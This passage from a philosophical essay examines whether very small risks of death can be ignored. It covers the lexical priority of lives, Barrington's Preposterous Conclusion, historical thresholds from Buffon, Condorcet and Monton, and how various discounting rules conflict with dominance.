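| Drive to the pharmacy | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Let the friend have the headache | −1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The same reasoning applies to almost everything people do. It makes an act wrong if some alternative is even slightly less likely to kill, whatever good the act would do. The act least likely to kill always remains permissible, but a life limited to such acts may not be a good one. Shelly Kagan pictured people who followed such a rule as "huddled in the corner, not daring to move". Barrington imagines a man who has a safe car but never drives it to work, because staying at home is even safer for other people, and who would presumably starve as a result.

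To escape this paralysis while still ranking deaths first, the driver needs the first number in the drive's score to be exactly zero, because even a tiny negative number would rule out the drive. The probability of killing someone is not zero, so she has to treat it as zero. Chad Lee-Stronach proposed this in 2018, and Smith builds it into the decision rule. In Smith's version, one ignores every outcome with a probability below t and then compares the options as before. If t is one in 50 million, the drive scores (0, 0), which beats letting the friend have the headache. Killing someone for certain still scores (−1, 0), so preventing headaches, however many, cannot justify it.

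Smith again permits the driver to ignore the risk without requiring it, but he gives the threshold a purpose that Adler's explanation leaves out. If she takes the possibility of a fatal crash into account, the choice becomes a matter of life and death and her friend's headache no longer counts. Smith concludes that ignoring small risks may be important even for an ideal agent who can calculate without effort, because it lets her give weight to lesser goods.

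However, what is permissible changes sharply at the threshold. If t is one in 50 million, the driver may take a one in 51 million chance of killing someone to spare her friend a headache, but not a one in 49 million chance to spare everyone on Earth a headache. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have also argued that such a view can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.

### Avoiding paralysis without ignoring small risks

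Martin Smith explores how decision theory could represent the view that life has lexical priority, but he does not argue for the view. Critics such as Michael Huemer see its problems with risk as a reason to reject it. They can argue that if people may drive to relieve a headache, then lives and headaches can be weighed against each other, though it would take a vast number of headaches to equal one death.

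Some people will more readily accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death than that such small risks count for nothing. But they can keep the priority of life without a threshold if each further headache counts for less than the one before. Suppose the first counts for 1, the second for ½, the third for ¼, and so on, so that their total never reaches 2. Let a death count for 2,000,000. No number of headaches can then outweigh a death, or even a one in a million chance of death. The risk of driving to the pharmacy counts for only 0.02, so relieving one headache is enough to justify the trip.

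Smith objects that this gives different weights to equally painful headaches. On the figures above, if six other people had headaches that the driver could not relieve, her friend's headache would count for only 1/64, or about 0.016. The drive would then be wrong because of the six strangers' headaches.

A duty not to kill can also be strong without being absolute. Adler discusses David McCarthy's view that imposing any risk of death on someone, however small, infringes a duty, but that large enough expected benefits can justify doing so. He illustrates it with a factory process that is expected to kill ten more people a year than a cleaner one but saves $70 million. At $6 million a death, the expected harm is $60 million. Anyone who takes the duty seriously will require the benefits to exceed the harm by much more than $10 million, so the process is wrong.

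If the risks were a hundred times smaller and the savings unchanged, the benefits would be about 117 times the harm, and the process might be acceptable. But if the savings were also a hundred times smaller, the process would be wrong again, even though nobody's risk of death would exceed one in a million. On this view, we can avoid forbidding every act that carries a risk of death without treating any probability as too low to count.

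Barrington offers a solution for people who insist that the duty is absolute. Under his rule, *filtered maximization*, an agent first rules out every act that is too likely to violate a duty, or whose possible violation is too severe given its probability, however good the act's other consequences. She then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. A short drive can pass the first step because its risk is low. The pink vaccine can pass too, but the clinician must still choose the clear one, because it is less likely to kill her patient and so has a higher expected value.

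This rule needs a cutoff above which benefits can't justify a risk of killing, but smaller risks still count. An absolutist can therefore avoid paralysis without treating a small chance of killing as zero.

### Barrington's Preposterous Conclusion

Combining a threshold with lexical priority can also create new problems. Barrington (2022), in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, examines *superiority*, the view that some number of great lives is better than any number of mediocre ones. Philosophers adopt it to avoid Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than any population of people with great lives. Kosonen has suggested combining superiority with a threshold, so that a guaranteed mediocre life can be better for each person than a tiny chance of a great one, even though a population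 of great lives is better overall.

Suppose chances below one in a million count for nothing, and a great life is one with a welfare level of at least 80. Option A gives one person a one in a million chance of a life at 80, and otherwise she never exists. Option Z guarantees her a mediocre life. The combined view favors A, because only A gives her any chance of a great life and that chance is just large enough to count. Barrington then makes A worse and Z better without changing the ranking:

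- The guaranteed life under Z can rise to just under 80. It is then very good, but it still isn't great, so A's chance of a great life still decides the matter.
- Where A would have led to nothing, it can lead to hell, a life at −100. The view looks only at the chance of a great life, so hell makes no difference.
- There can be a further state, slightly less probable than one in a million, in which A leads to hell and Z to heaven, a life at 100. The view ignores this state.
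- There can be a million such states. The view ignores every one of them, even though their probabilities add up to 0.999.

Finally, Barrington replaces the one person with n people, where n can be arbitrarily large. In the single state where A goes well, it produces ten billion lives at 80. Barrington assumes that this many great lives are better than any number of lesser ones.

| Option | State 1 (probability 0.000999) | State 2 (probability 0.000001) | A million further states (total probability 0.999) |
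|---|---|---|---|
| A | n people in hell | Ten billion barely great lives | n people in hell |
| Z | n very good lives | n very good lives | n people in heaven |

The combined view still ranks A above Z. This is the Preposterous Conclusion, and it holds however many people are involved. In A, all of them face near-certain hell, and otherwise a small fraction of them have barely great lives. In Z, the same number of people all have near-certain heaven, and otherwise they all have very good lives.

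A defender could give avoiding horrible lives the same priority as gaining great ones. But Barrington can then make the bad lives under A slightly too good to count as horrible. If the defender extends this priority to avoiding every life not worth living, the view implies that we should reject a near-certain very good life to avoid a one in a million chance of a life that falls just short of being worth living.

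A better reply is to apply the threshold to the total chance of a great life under each option. Option Z gives a 0.999 chance of heaven, which is far too high to ignore. Barrington accepts that this would avoid the problem, but finds it unclear how such a view would stop very improbable great lives from adding to an option's value.

The Preposterous Conclusion concerns great and mediocre lives, so it does not follow from giving lives priority over headaches alone. But ignoring improbable states one by one causes trouble for that view too. Suppose a procedure could kill everyone in a town in a million different ways, each slightly less probable than one in a million, for a total probability of 99.9%. The alternative has exactly a one in a million chance of killing one person. Someone who ignores each of the million ways separately will choose the procedure that almost certainly kills the whole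 town. If she also gives lives priority over headaches, she will choose it even if it gives everyone else on Earth a headache.

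## Where the cutoff should lie, and whether any cutoff is arbitrary

Anyone who believes in a negligibility threshold has to say roughly where it lies. Buffon, Condorcet and Monton each gave a number and a reason for it, but their numbers span about eleven orders of magnitude.

### Three proposed values

Buffon, a French naturalist, explained his choice of cutoff in an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. He thought nothing affects people more than the fear of death, so a chance too small to make a man fear death should not make him fear or hope for anything else. Mortality tables put the odds against a 56-year-old man dying within 24 hours at 10,189 to 1, yet healthy men of that age, who have plenty of sense and experience, don't worry about dying before tomorrow. Buffon concluded that any chance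 below one in 10,000 should count as zero. Someone who buys a ticket in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks therefore has no reason to hope. Buffon added that even if this person bought a ticket every day, one could bet him at even odds that he would die before winning.

The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed that people are calm about the coming day, but thought their calm was "the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death, with our name on one of ten thousand tickets, and asked whether we would feel perfectly at ease. Hardly anyone would, though the risk is about the same as the daily risk to the man in Buffon's example. Buffon's evidence may therefore show only that people don't think about this risk, not that it doesn't matter.

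Daniel Bernoulli wrote to Buffon in 1762 to approve of his method but suggested a cutoff of one in 100,000, because the mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. Buffon granted that a healthy man's risk is a little lower than the tables show, but he saw no need for Bernoulli's cutoff and said the difference would not affect his main conclusions. That is plausible for the St. Petersburg game, where using Bernoulli's cutoff raises the price worth paying to play from about $13 to about $16. But a job with a one in 50,000 chance of death each day would be negligibly dangerous by Buffon's cutoff and not by Bernoulli's.

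The mathematician Condorcet proposed a cutoff of one in 144,768. Kosonen reports that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, a difference nobody would worry about. Because it is an increase in risk rather than a total risk, it is a closer match for the driver, who adds a little to the dangers a pedestrian already faces. But a man may not worry about a small increase in his risk of death because he has grown used to the rest of it, and Gibbon's question applies to him too.

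Monton based his threshold of about one in two quadrillion on what he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. As Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains, he would pay $50 if each extra dollar were worth as much to him as the last. Each prize adds a dollar to the game's expected value, so he must be counting the first fifty prizes and ignoring the rest. The fiftieth prize has the same probability as fifty tails in a row, about one in 1.1 quadrillion. The next has half that probability, and his threshold lies between the two.

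| | Threshold | Where the number comes from | Price of the St. Petersburg game | Is a one in a billion chance of killing someone negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | About $13 | Yes |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The rise in a man's daily chance of dying between 37 and 47 | About $17 | Yes |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The $50 he would pay for the game | $50 | No |

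Under Monton's method, each extra dollar a player would pay for the coin game halves the threshold, so a player who can't decide between $40 and $50 is undecided between thresholds that differ by a factor of about a thousand. Few people have such exact views about what a strange game is worth. It would also be odd if a $37 difference in what two men would pay for the game settled whether a driver may ignore the danger to a pedestrian.

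Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds are risks per day, and Buffon's adds up to about one in 28 over a year. Monton's is not tied to any period of time.

### Why one number and not the next

People call thresholds arbitrary for different reasons, which need different answers. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, distinguishes the objection that nothing favors one number over another from the objection that the principles of rational choice should not change at any number. Critics also object that no number excludes exactly the right gambles, and that if each person sets their own threshold, whoever imposes a risk decides how much of it counts.

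An old handbook on annuities, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, mentions Buffon's and Condorcet's fractions but does not pursue them, because any such fraction is obviously arbitrary. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, wrote that there is usually no good theoretical reason to put a very small probability at one in 100,000 rather than one in ten billion. Selten was discussing estimates of probability, and he took this as a reason not to worry much about small differences between tiny chances. But the same uncertainty makes a threshold hard to use, because someone who can't tell whether a risk is one in 100,000 or one in ten billion can't tell whether it is below one in a million.

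Many sensible rules contain a number that could have been slightly different. A country that lets people vote at 18 could have chosen 17 or 19, since people's judgment does not suddenly improve at any of these ages. It should still have a voting age, because small children should not vote and officials need a rule they can apply. A defender of thresholds can similarly say that there are good reasons to have a cutoff somewhere and that any number within some range would do. This is an adequate answer to someone who asks only why t is one in a million and not one in 1.1 million.

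But a voting age is a substitute for maturity, which officials can't easily measure. Some 17-year-olds are mature, and officials disregard this because testing everyone would be too much trouble. A threshold defended in the same way is a rule of thumb of the kind Adler allows, and the pedestrian's risk keeps whatever weight it had. Someone who says the risk has no weight needs the threshold to mark a real change in what matters, so it is fair to ask why the change happens there. Countries that disagree about the voting age also tend to differ by only a few years, whereas Buffon's and Monton's figures leave an enormous range of possible thresholds.

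### The jump at the threshold

Even if the exact number doesn't matter, it is strange for a minute change in probability to take a risk from no weight to full weight. Rethink Priorities considers the reply that nature may work this way too, since things behave very differently at the scale of atoms. But physicists can explain why behavior changes at that scale and roughly where, and nobody has given a similar explanation for the threshold t.

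Suppose t is one in a million, and a water company can disinfect its supply in two ways. Process A has a 1.01 in a million chance of a fault that would kill one customer. Process B has a 0.99 in a million chance of a fault that would kill a thousand. The table values each death at $6 million, the figure from Adler's example. In its last column, a risk's weight rises gradually from zero at one in a million to full weight at one in 100,000.

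| Process | Expected deaths | Cost of the risk at full weight | Cost with a sharp threshold | Cost with a gradual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00000101 | $6.06 | $6.06 | Less than 1 cent |
| B | 0.00099 | $5,940 | $0 | $0 |

With a sharp threshold, the company should pay up to $6.06 to use process B instead of A, although B's expected deaths are about 980 times higher. Beckstead and Thomas call the corresponding result for benefits *threshold timidity*. It implies that if the chance of creating 10^80 lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one life. They find the version for harms untenable.

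How much the jump at the threshold matters depends on what is at stake. If one death is valued at $6 million, the cost of a risk jumps from zero to $600 at Buffon's threshold, about $41 at Condorcet's, and three billionths of a dollar at Monton's. Someone who sets t very low and weighs lives against other goods can accept a jump as small as Monton's if only one life is at risk. The jump matters far more when thousands of lives are at risk, or when lives have lexical priority, in which case a risk just above t outweighs any number of headaches.

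The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a remedy it credits to Monton, in which the weight given to a possibility shrinks smoothly to zero as its probability falls toward t. On the gradual scale in the table, the company would pay less than a cent to use process B instead of A, though it would still choose B if the two cost the same. The essay concedes that anything above the cutoff still outweighs anything below it, and calls this "more of a feature than a bug" for people who find discounting plausible. It looks like a feature when the ignored possibility is a mugger's far-fetched claim, but not when it is the death of a thousand customers.

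For a single death, the gradual scale removes the jump, because a risk just above t counts for almost nothing. But the jump remains if the possible number of deaths has no limit. A large enough number makes up for any positive weight, however small, but not for a weight of zero, so a possible catastrophe could outweigh any sacrifice if its probability were just above t and count for nothing if it were just below. This fits Beckstead and Thomas's remark that a smoother function would change none of their arguments. A function that never reaches zero avoids the problem, but it has no threshold, so the mugger can again name a reward large enough to get his victim's money. The gradual scale also needs a second number, the point at which a risk gets its full weight, and that number is no easier to justify than t.

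Another reply is that t is vague. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, but no particular hair makes the difference. In the same way, one in ten million might clearly be negligible and one in 100,000 clearly not, with no exact cutoff between them. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a reason for choosing one number over its neighbor, since the defender no longer claims there is an exact number.

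It is less clear that vagueness removes the jump. Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so the jump is still there but the company can't find it. Others think that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, none of which is the correct one. But every acceptable way of making "negligible" precise puts a jump somewhere, so it is still true that there is one. If borderline risks instead count for something between nothing and their full weight, the vague threshold has become a gradual scale, with the limits just described. Hayden Wilkinson, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, allows that the probability at which the change happens "might be unknown or vague" but still treats the change as a discontinuity.

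Vagueness about baldness is also harmless because little depends on a single hair, but in the water company's case, the choice of cutoff determines whether a thousand possible deaths count at all.

### Gambles on the wrong side

Beckstead and Thomas object that a bet just above the threshold is hardly better than one just below it. This leads them to conclude more broadly that no threshold excludes all the objectionable long shots and only those. The threshold would have to be low enough to allow sensible precautions and high enough to rule out the mugger's offer.

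Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 is too high. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a point made by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death and that nobody thinks a driver fanatical for wearing a seat belt. Drivers who applied Buffon's threshold to each journey separately would have no reason to wear one on any trip shorter than 50,000 miles.

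Monton's threshold is too low. If a victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, that probability is still above the threshold, so she must take the offer seriously and, if the promised reward is large enough, pay.

There seems to be plenty of room between these values. If t is one in a trillion, drivers wear their seat belts and this victim keeps her money. But if another stranger has a two in a trillion chance of telling the truth, his victim has to pay him if he promises enough. Now suppose a government could spend one dollar to remove a half in a trillion chance that everyone on Earth will be killed. That is 0.004 expected deaths, worth $24,000 at $6 million a death, yet the government would have to ignore it. The second stranger is more likely to be telling the truth than the disaster is to happen, so any threshold that excludes his offer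 also excludes the precaution.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might help, because it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. Kosonen agrees that this could reduce the problem somewhat. It would help with bets we find hard to judge. But if the threshold t is vague and lies somewhere around one in a trillion, it is unclear both whether to pay the stranger and whether to spend the dollar. Most people who dislike fanaticism would think both answers obvious.

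In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small chances leads to either similarly fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Making the procedure vague doesn't avoid this dilemma if being vague means having many acceptable precise versions, because each version faces it.

The threshold could instead vary with the context. In *Natural Law decision theory*, Pruss (2017) thinks an hour in an uncomfortable chair might not be worth a one in 10^1000 chance of any finite length of bliss, but is worth a 45% chance of a thousand years of it. He asks where to draw the line between such cases, and the answer need not be the same for every decision. Rethink Priorities compares thresholds to significance tests, in which scientists reject a hypothesis if their results would be improbable enough were it true, often using a 5% cutoff. They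 know this will sometimes lead them to reject a true hypothesis, and many accept that the cutoff should depend partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

If t worked like that, it would be lower when more lives were at stake, and the government could spend its dollar. But this contradicts the claim in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that tiny chances count for nothing whatever the utilities. A threshold inversely proportional to the harm amounts to a limit on expected value, like Joseph Fiksel's. That may be a reasonable way to save effort, but if it is applied to benefits, the mugger can always promise enough to raise the expected value of his offer above the limit. A threshold that varies with something other than the stakes, such as who bears the risk, doesn't have this problem.

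### Who chooses the threshold

According to Kosonen, Monton thinks that no single threshold is right for everybody and that each person's is "subjective within reason". The old handbook on annuities suggests that it may be useful for people to find out what risk their temperament lets them disregard. Rethink Priorities finds little to object to here, because decision theory is about getting people what they want. A personal threshold is reasonable for a gambler who stakes her own money.

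Letting people set their own thresholds is much less reasonable when somebody else may die. Suppose two drivers each have a one in 50 million chance of killing the same pedestrian. One has a threshold of one in ten million and the other a threshold of one in a billion. Only the first driver may ignore the pedestrian, though both put her in equal danger. A driver could even avoid having to consider her by caring less about small risks.

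Monton's best reply is that "within reason" rules this out. Courts deciding whether someone was negligent usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, not how much danger the defendant was willing to impose on others. But then the answer in the cases that matter depends on which thresholds are reasonable, and we can't work that out from Monton's own threshold. The driver's one in a billion risk lies between his threshold and Buffon's. If both are reasonable, she may choose whichever suits her, and if only one is, we need an argument against the other.

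The person at risk could set the cutoff instead. If a pedestrian ignores a one in a billion chance of death when she crosses the street for a coffee, perhaps she can't complain when a driver ignores the same chance of killing her. But she takes the first risk for her own benefit, and the driver's trip to the library doesn't benefit her. Drivers also pass hundreds of people whose thresholds they don't know, and if each pedestrian's threshold counted, the most anxious pedestrian would set the standard for everyone.

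Buffon discussed a case in which someone else would bear the loss. A man who receives a large sum to keep for a friend will make a note of it the same day. This looks like a precaution against dying overnight, a risk Buffon had said should count for nothing. He answered that people often do more for others than for themselves, and that the man writes the note out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, not because he fears death. But the owner would need no reassurance if the chance of his friend dying before returning the money deserved no weight. A threshold that suits a man thinking about his own death may therefore be too high when he is looking after someone else's money, and presumably also when he could cause someone else's death.

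## What exactly is ignored, and how thresholds conflict with dominance

Two people who agree on a threshold of one in a million may still disagree about what to do, because there are different ways to ignore probabilities below it. Kosonen considers several methods. The simple ones conflict with dominance, the idea that one option is better than another if it cannot turn out worse and might turn out better. The more complicated ones avoid some of these conflicts but make it harder to say that a driver may ignore the risk to a pedestrian.

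### Crossing out improbable outcomes

The simplest procedure is *naive discounting*. For each option, it removes any outcome with a probability below t, divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one, and then calculates expected utility as usual. Equally good outcomes count as the same outcome. Without some such rule, a sufficiently detailed description would make every outcome too improbable to count.

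Suppose a hospital could run an extra test on blood it has already drawn. The test costs nothing and has a one in ten million chance of saving the patient's life. If the threshold t is one in a million, the hospital ignores the outcome in which the test saves the patient. Running the test then ranks equally with not running it, so the hospital has no reason to run it. But the test can't make things worse and might save the patient, so by statewise dominance the hospital should run it.

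Dominance is one of the hardest principles of choice to give up. Kosonen quotes the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell: "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right." Russell argues that we compare options beforehand to get better results, so if we already know that one option will turn out better than another, we know what the comparison was supposed to tell us.

### Using small chances to break ties

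An obvious fix is to let improbable outcomes break ties. In *lexical discounting*, one first compares the options as in naive discounting. If they come out equal, one compares their ordinary expected utilities, which include the improbable outcomes. The hospital then has a reason to run the test if it is free, but not if it costs a penny. Probable outcomes take priority over improbable ones, in the way that some people give lives priority over headaches. Kosonen notes that calling this "discounting small probabilities to zero" is slightly misleading, since they still count when nothing else separates the options.

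When the probable outcomes are equal, tiny chances of vast stakes count in full again. Someone who follows this procedure must then prefer a one in 10^30 chance of saving 10^40 people to a one in ten million chance of saving one. Kosonen mentions that having several thresholds might solve this, with chances in each range taking priority over those in the range below.

A more serious problem arises when there is no tie. Kosonen shows this with a threshold of 0.03, which is implausibly high but keeps the arithmetic short. Her example uses dollars, but it works just as well with lives. Suppose a rescue coordinator has two plans for evacuating a ferry, and the weather determines how many people each plan would save.

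| Plan | State 1 (probability 0.49) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.01) | State 4 (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 saved | 10 saved | 100 saved | None saved |
| B | 10 saved | 100 saved | 100 saved | None saved |

Plan B saves 90 more people than plan A in state 2 and the same number in every other state. The ordinary expected number of lives saved is 0.5 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 6 for A and 0.49 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 6.9 for B.

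With lexical discounting, the coordinator gets the opposite answer. Plan A has a 0.01 chance of saving 100 people, which is below the threshold, so she crosses that outcome out. This leaves a total probability of 0.99, of which 0.5 is the chance of saving ten, so A scores 0.5/0.99 × 10, or about 5.05. Plan B's 0.02 chance of saving 100 people is also below the threshold. Crossing it out leaves 0.98, of which 0.49 is the chance of saving ten, so B scores 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5. The coordinator therefore prefers A and doesn't reach the tiebreaker.

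Plan B loses because it does better in state 2. Under plan A, state 2 is one of the ways of saving ten people, which is probable overall. Under plan B, state 2 leads to saving 100 people, which is improbable, so she ignores it. Even if B saved only 11 people in state 2, one more than A, she would ignore the 0.01 chance of saving exactly 11, and B would still score 5.

A more realistic threshold only makes the difference smaller. If t is one in a million and states 2 and 3 each have a probability of four in ten million, with the rest divided equally between states 1 and 4, A still scores higher, by about two millionths of a life.

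### Crossing out improbable states

The coordinator went wrong by ignoring state 2 for one plan and not for the other. Under *state discounting*, she ignores improbable states instead of improbable outcomes, so states 2 and 3 drop out for both plans. The plans do equally well in the two remaining states, so they tie at 5, and the tiebreaker favors B.

State discounting also suits people who apply the idea of negligibility to the difference an act makes. In Adler's example, a toxin raises Jim's chance of getting cancer from 0.01 to 0.0101. If t is one in a thousand, cancer is too probable an outcome to ignore, so the toxin's effect counts in full. But suppose we divide the possibilities into states in which Jim gets cancer either way, avoids it either way, or gets it only if he is exposed to the toxin. The last state has a probability of 0.0001, so someone who uses state discounting will ignore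 it and treat the exposure as harmless.

Ignoring a state affects other decisions too. Barrington points out that someone who gives a state a probability of zero will not take any bet on it. A factory owner who ignores the state in which the toxin gives Jim cancer should refuse to pay even a penny for a policy that would give Jim's family a million dollars if that happened, though the policy's expected value is about $100.

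State discounting also requires deciding where one state ends and the next begins. Kosonen suggests treating circumstances as a single state if the differences between them don't affect how good the options' results are. That leaves open which options to look at, and she considers three answers.

In the *pairwise* version, we compare two options at a time and divide the states afresh for each pair. Suppose t is 0.02 and the results of three rescue plans depend on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100. Plan X saves 1,000 people if the number is 1 or 2, and nobody otherwise. Plan Y saves ten people whatever the number is. Plan Z saves 1,000 people if the number is 1, and one person otherwise.

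| Comparison | States crossed out | Scores | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | None | X 20, Y 10 | X |
| Y and Z | The number is 1 | Y 10, Z 1 | Y |
| Z and X | The number is 1; the number is 2 | Z 1, X 0 | Z |

When the coordinator compares X with Y, drawing a 1 has the same results as drawing a 2, so together they form a single state with a probability of 0.02, just high enough to count. When she compares X with Z, the two draws have different results, because Z saves 1,000 people on a 1 but only one person on a 2. They are separate states with a probability of 0.01 each, so she ignores both. X is therefore better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. If all three plans are available, she has no best choice.

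In the *set-dependent* version, she divides the states once, looking at all the available options together. With all three plans available, a 1 and a 2 are separate states, so she ignores both. Y then saves ten people, Z saves one and X saves nobody, so she chooses Y. But if Z were not available, she would choose X over Y. Learning about Z, a plan she is not going to use, makes her give up a 2% chance of saving a thousand people in favor of saving ten. This violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that an option permissible in a larger set is also permissible in any smaller set that contains it. Her preferences are also circular again if someone offers her the plans two at a time.

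Both versions also conflict with stochastic dominance. Suppose the ferry plans have the same chances as before, but a separate random event determines the result of each. Kosonen uses two coins, each with a small chance of landing on its edge. With t at 0.03, every combination of events in which either plan saves 100 people is too improbable to count, so the coordinator ignores them all and again scores A at 5.05 and B at 5. But both plans have a 0.51 chance of saving at least ten people, and B is twice as likely as A to save 100, so B is better by stochastic dominance. State discounting favored B when the same weather affected both plans, so its ranking depends on how the plans' results are connected, even though this doesn't change either plan's chances of saving a given number of people.

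In the *baseline* version, she compares each option with the status quo, which usually means doing nothing. Each option's score doesn't depend on what else is available, so her preferences can't form a cycle. But she repeats the first mistake in the original ferry case. Compared with doing nothing, plan A has the same result in states 1 and 2, so they merge and she counts both. Plan B has the same result in states 2 and 3, which merge into a state with a probability of 0.02, and she ignores it. The scores are again 5.05 and 5, which violates statewise dominance.

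### Trimming the extremes

All these procedures treat a result as negligible if that particular outcome or state is improbable. *Stochastic discounting* depends instead on the chance of doing at least that well. For possible gains x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, from smallest to largest, one adds up

x₁ × P(at least x₁) + (x₂ − x₁) × P(at least x₂) + (x₃ − x₂) × P(at least x₃) + …

and stops when the probability falls below t. One treats losses the same way, starting with the smallest, and adds the two totals. Without the stopping rule, this would be an ordinary calculation of expected utility. The rule has the effect of treating an improbably large gain as if it were only as large as the last gain that counts.

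Each ferry plan has a 0.51 chance of saving at least ten people, worth 0.51 × 10 = 5.1. The chance of saving 100 is only 0.01 for plan A and 0.02 for plan B, so the coordinator adds nothing for lives beyond the first ten under either plan. The plans tie, and B wins on ordinary expected utility. Improving plan A's result in state 2 no longer removes that state from the calculation, because a plan that saves 100 people also saves at least ten.

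This procedure needs a zero point from which to measure gains and losses. Kosonen considers using either an absolute zero, meaning an objectively neutral level of value, or the status quo. Suppose t is 0.02 and someone can either take $1 for certain or accept a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10. If she has no money, she ignores the possible loss and takes the gamble. If she has $2,000 and measures from absolute zero, she will have at least $1,000 whatever happens, so she does not ignore the possible loss. The gamble would leave her with just under $2,000 on average, so she prefers the certain $1, which would leave her with $2,001.

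An absolute zero leads to strange results in the driver's case as well. Suppose she measures the value of the whole world and is certain that it is positive overall. Killing the pedestrian would leave that value positive but slightly lower, so the one in a billion risk counts in full. If she is certain that the world is bad overall, the death would be an improbable further loss, so she ignores it. But whether the world is good or bad overall should not affect whether she may ignore the danger to this pedestrian.

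*Tail discounting*, which Beckstead and Thomas proposed as a cleaned-up version of Nicolausian discounting, does not need a zero point. Kosonen gives an exact form of the rule:

1. Rank the option's possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Remove a total probability of t from the bottom of the ranking and another t from the top. If only part of an outcome's probability lies within the amount to be removed, remove just that part.
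3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they add up to one, and calculate expected utility.
4. If two options tie, choose the one with the higher expected utility when nothing is removed.

For plan A, the coordinator removes 0.03 of probability from the best outcomes: the 0.01 chance of saving 100 people and 0.02 of the chance of saving ten. For plan B, she removes the 0.02 chance of saving 100 and 0.01 of the chance of saving ten. Both plans keep a 0.48 chance of saving ten. She also removes 0.03 from the chance of saving nobody, which leaves 0.46. Each plan's score is therefore 0.48/0.94 × 10, or about 5.11. Since the plans tie, she compares the expected number of people saved before anything was removed, which is 6 for A and 6.9 for B, and chooses B.

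The rule works only if she removes the same total probability from both plans. If she removed only whole outcomes, she would take 0.01 from the top of A and 0.02 from the top of B. If she then took nothing from the bottom, she would get 5.05 and 5 again. Beckstead and Thomas describe the rule in words as comparing the expected value of each option's "normal outcomes", which could suggest this cruder method, but their formula avoids the mistake.

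The rule respects stochastic dominance in general. Suppose an option has a probability p of reaching some level of value. Trimming changes p to (p − t)/(1 − 2t), or to zero if p is below t, or to one if p is above 1 − t. The trimmed probability never falls as p rises. An option that stochastically dominates another is at least as likely to reach each level, so its score is at least as high. If the scores are equal, it wins the tiebreaker.

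Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, starts with a game that shows why such a rule is needed. A player receives a number of dollars chosen at random from −1 up to some very large number. Suppose the largest is 998, so there are a thousand equally likely results, and the threshold is one in 200. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result has a probability of one in a thousand, so naive discounting ignores them all. Pruss considers ignoring results only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but then it is unclear which ones to ignore.

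Pruss's own solution is to split the threshold between the two ends and replace the extreme values instead of deleting them. In this game, the player treats the two lowest results as $1 and the two highest as $996, and the average stays at $498.50. Doing the same to the ferry plans, with 0.03 cut off at each end, gives both a score of 5.1. He does not mention a tiebreaker, and without one the coordinator would have no reason to prefer B and the hospital would have no reason to run its free test.

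### When a pedestrian's death is not an extreme outcome

Tail discounting respects dominance, but it ignores an improbable outcome only if that outcome is among the best or worst that could happen. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen points out that even a tiny chance of human extinction would count if there were a high enough chance of something better and a high enough chance of something worse.

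The same feature helps the mugger if his victim thinks she has a non-negligible chance of going to heaven anyway. A thousand quadrillion happy days is then not among her most extreme possible outcomes, so she can't dismiss his offer by ignoring the highest-ranked outcomes.

Whether tail discounting lets the driver ignore the pedestrian therefore depends on which outcomes she ranks. If she considers only the effects of her trip, killing the pedestrian is the worst outcome. Its probability is one in a billion, so with t at one in a million she removes it. But if she ranks outcomes by how many people die on the country's roads that day, the total might easily be 80 or 120. Killing the pedestrian would add one death to a total that would probably be ordinary. That outcome would then fall somewhere in the middle of the ranking, and she would have to give the risk almost exactly its full weight.

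A defender of thresholds could let her ignore the pedestrian in this case too by applying the threshold only to gains and losses relative to the status quo. Kosonen describes such versions of both stochastic and tail discounting. But they conflict with stochastic dominance in the earlier case of the distant planet. If t is 0.03, someone who considers only gains ignores the 2% chance of creating 99 happy lives and prefers creating one for certain. Yet the gamble stochastically dominates the certain option when she also counts the people on the distant planet.

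Kosonen traces this to Hayden Wilkinson's result that any view that rejects fanaticism must violate either stochastic dominance or *separability*, the principle that whatever is the same under both options should not affect which is better. Tail discounting violates separability. If the driver ranks outcomes by the day's road deaths, she may ignore the pedestrian if she knows exactly how many other people will die, but not if she is unsure. It is strange for the pedestrian's claim to depend on whether the driver knows this. The defender can respect stochastic dominance or let the driver ignore the pedestrian whatever happens to strangers, but none of these versions does both.

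Tail discounting has other problems. Someone who follows it can end up paying for something she could have kept for free, and Cibinel's dilemma for precise procedures also applies to it.

### Monton's replies

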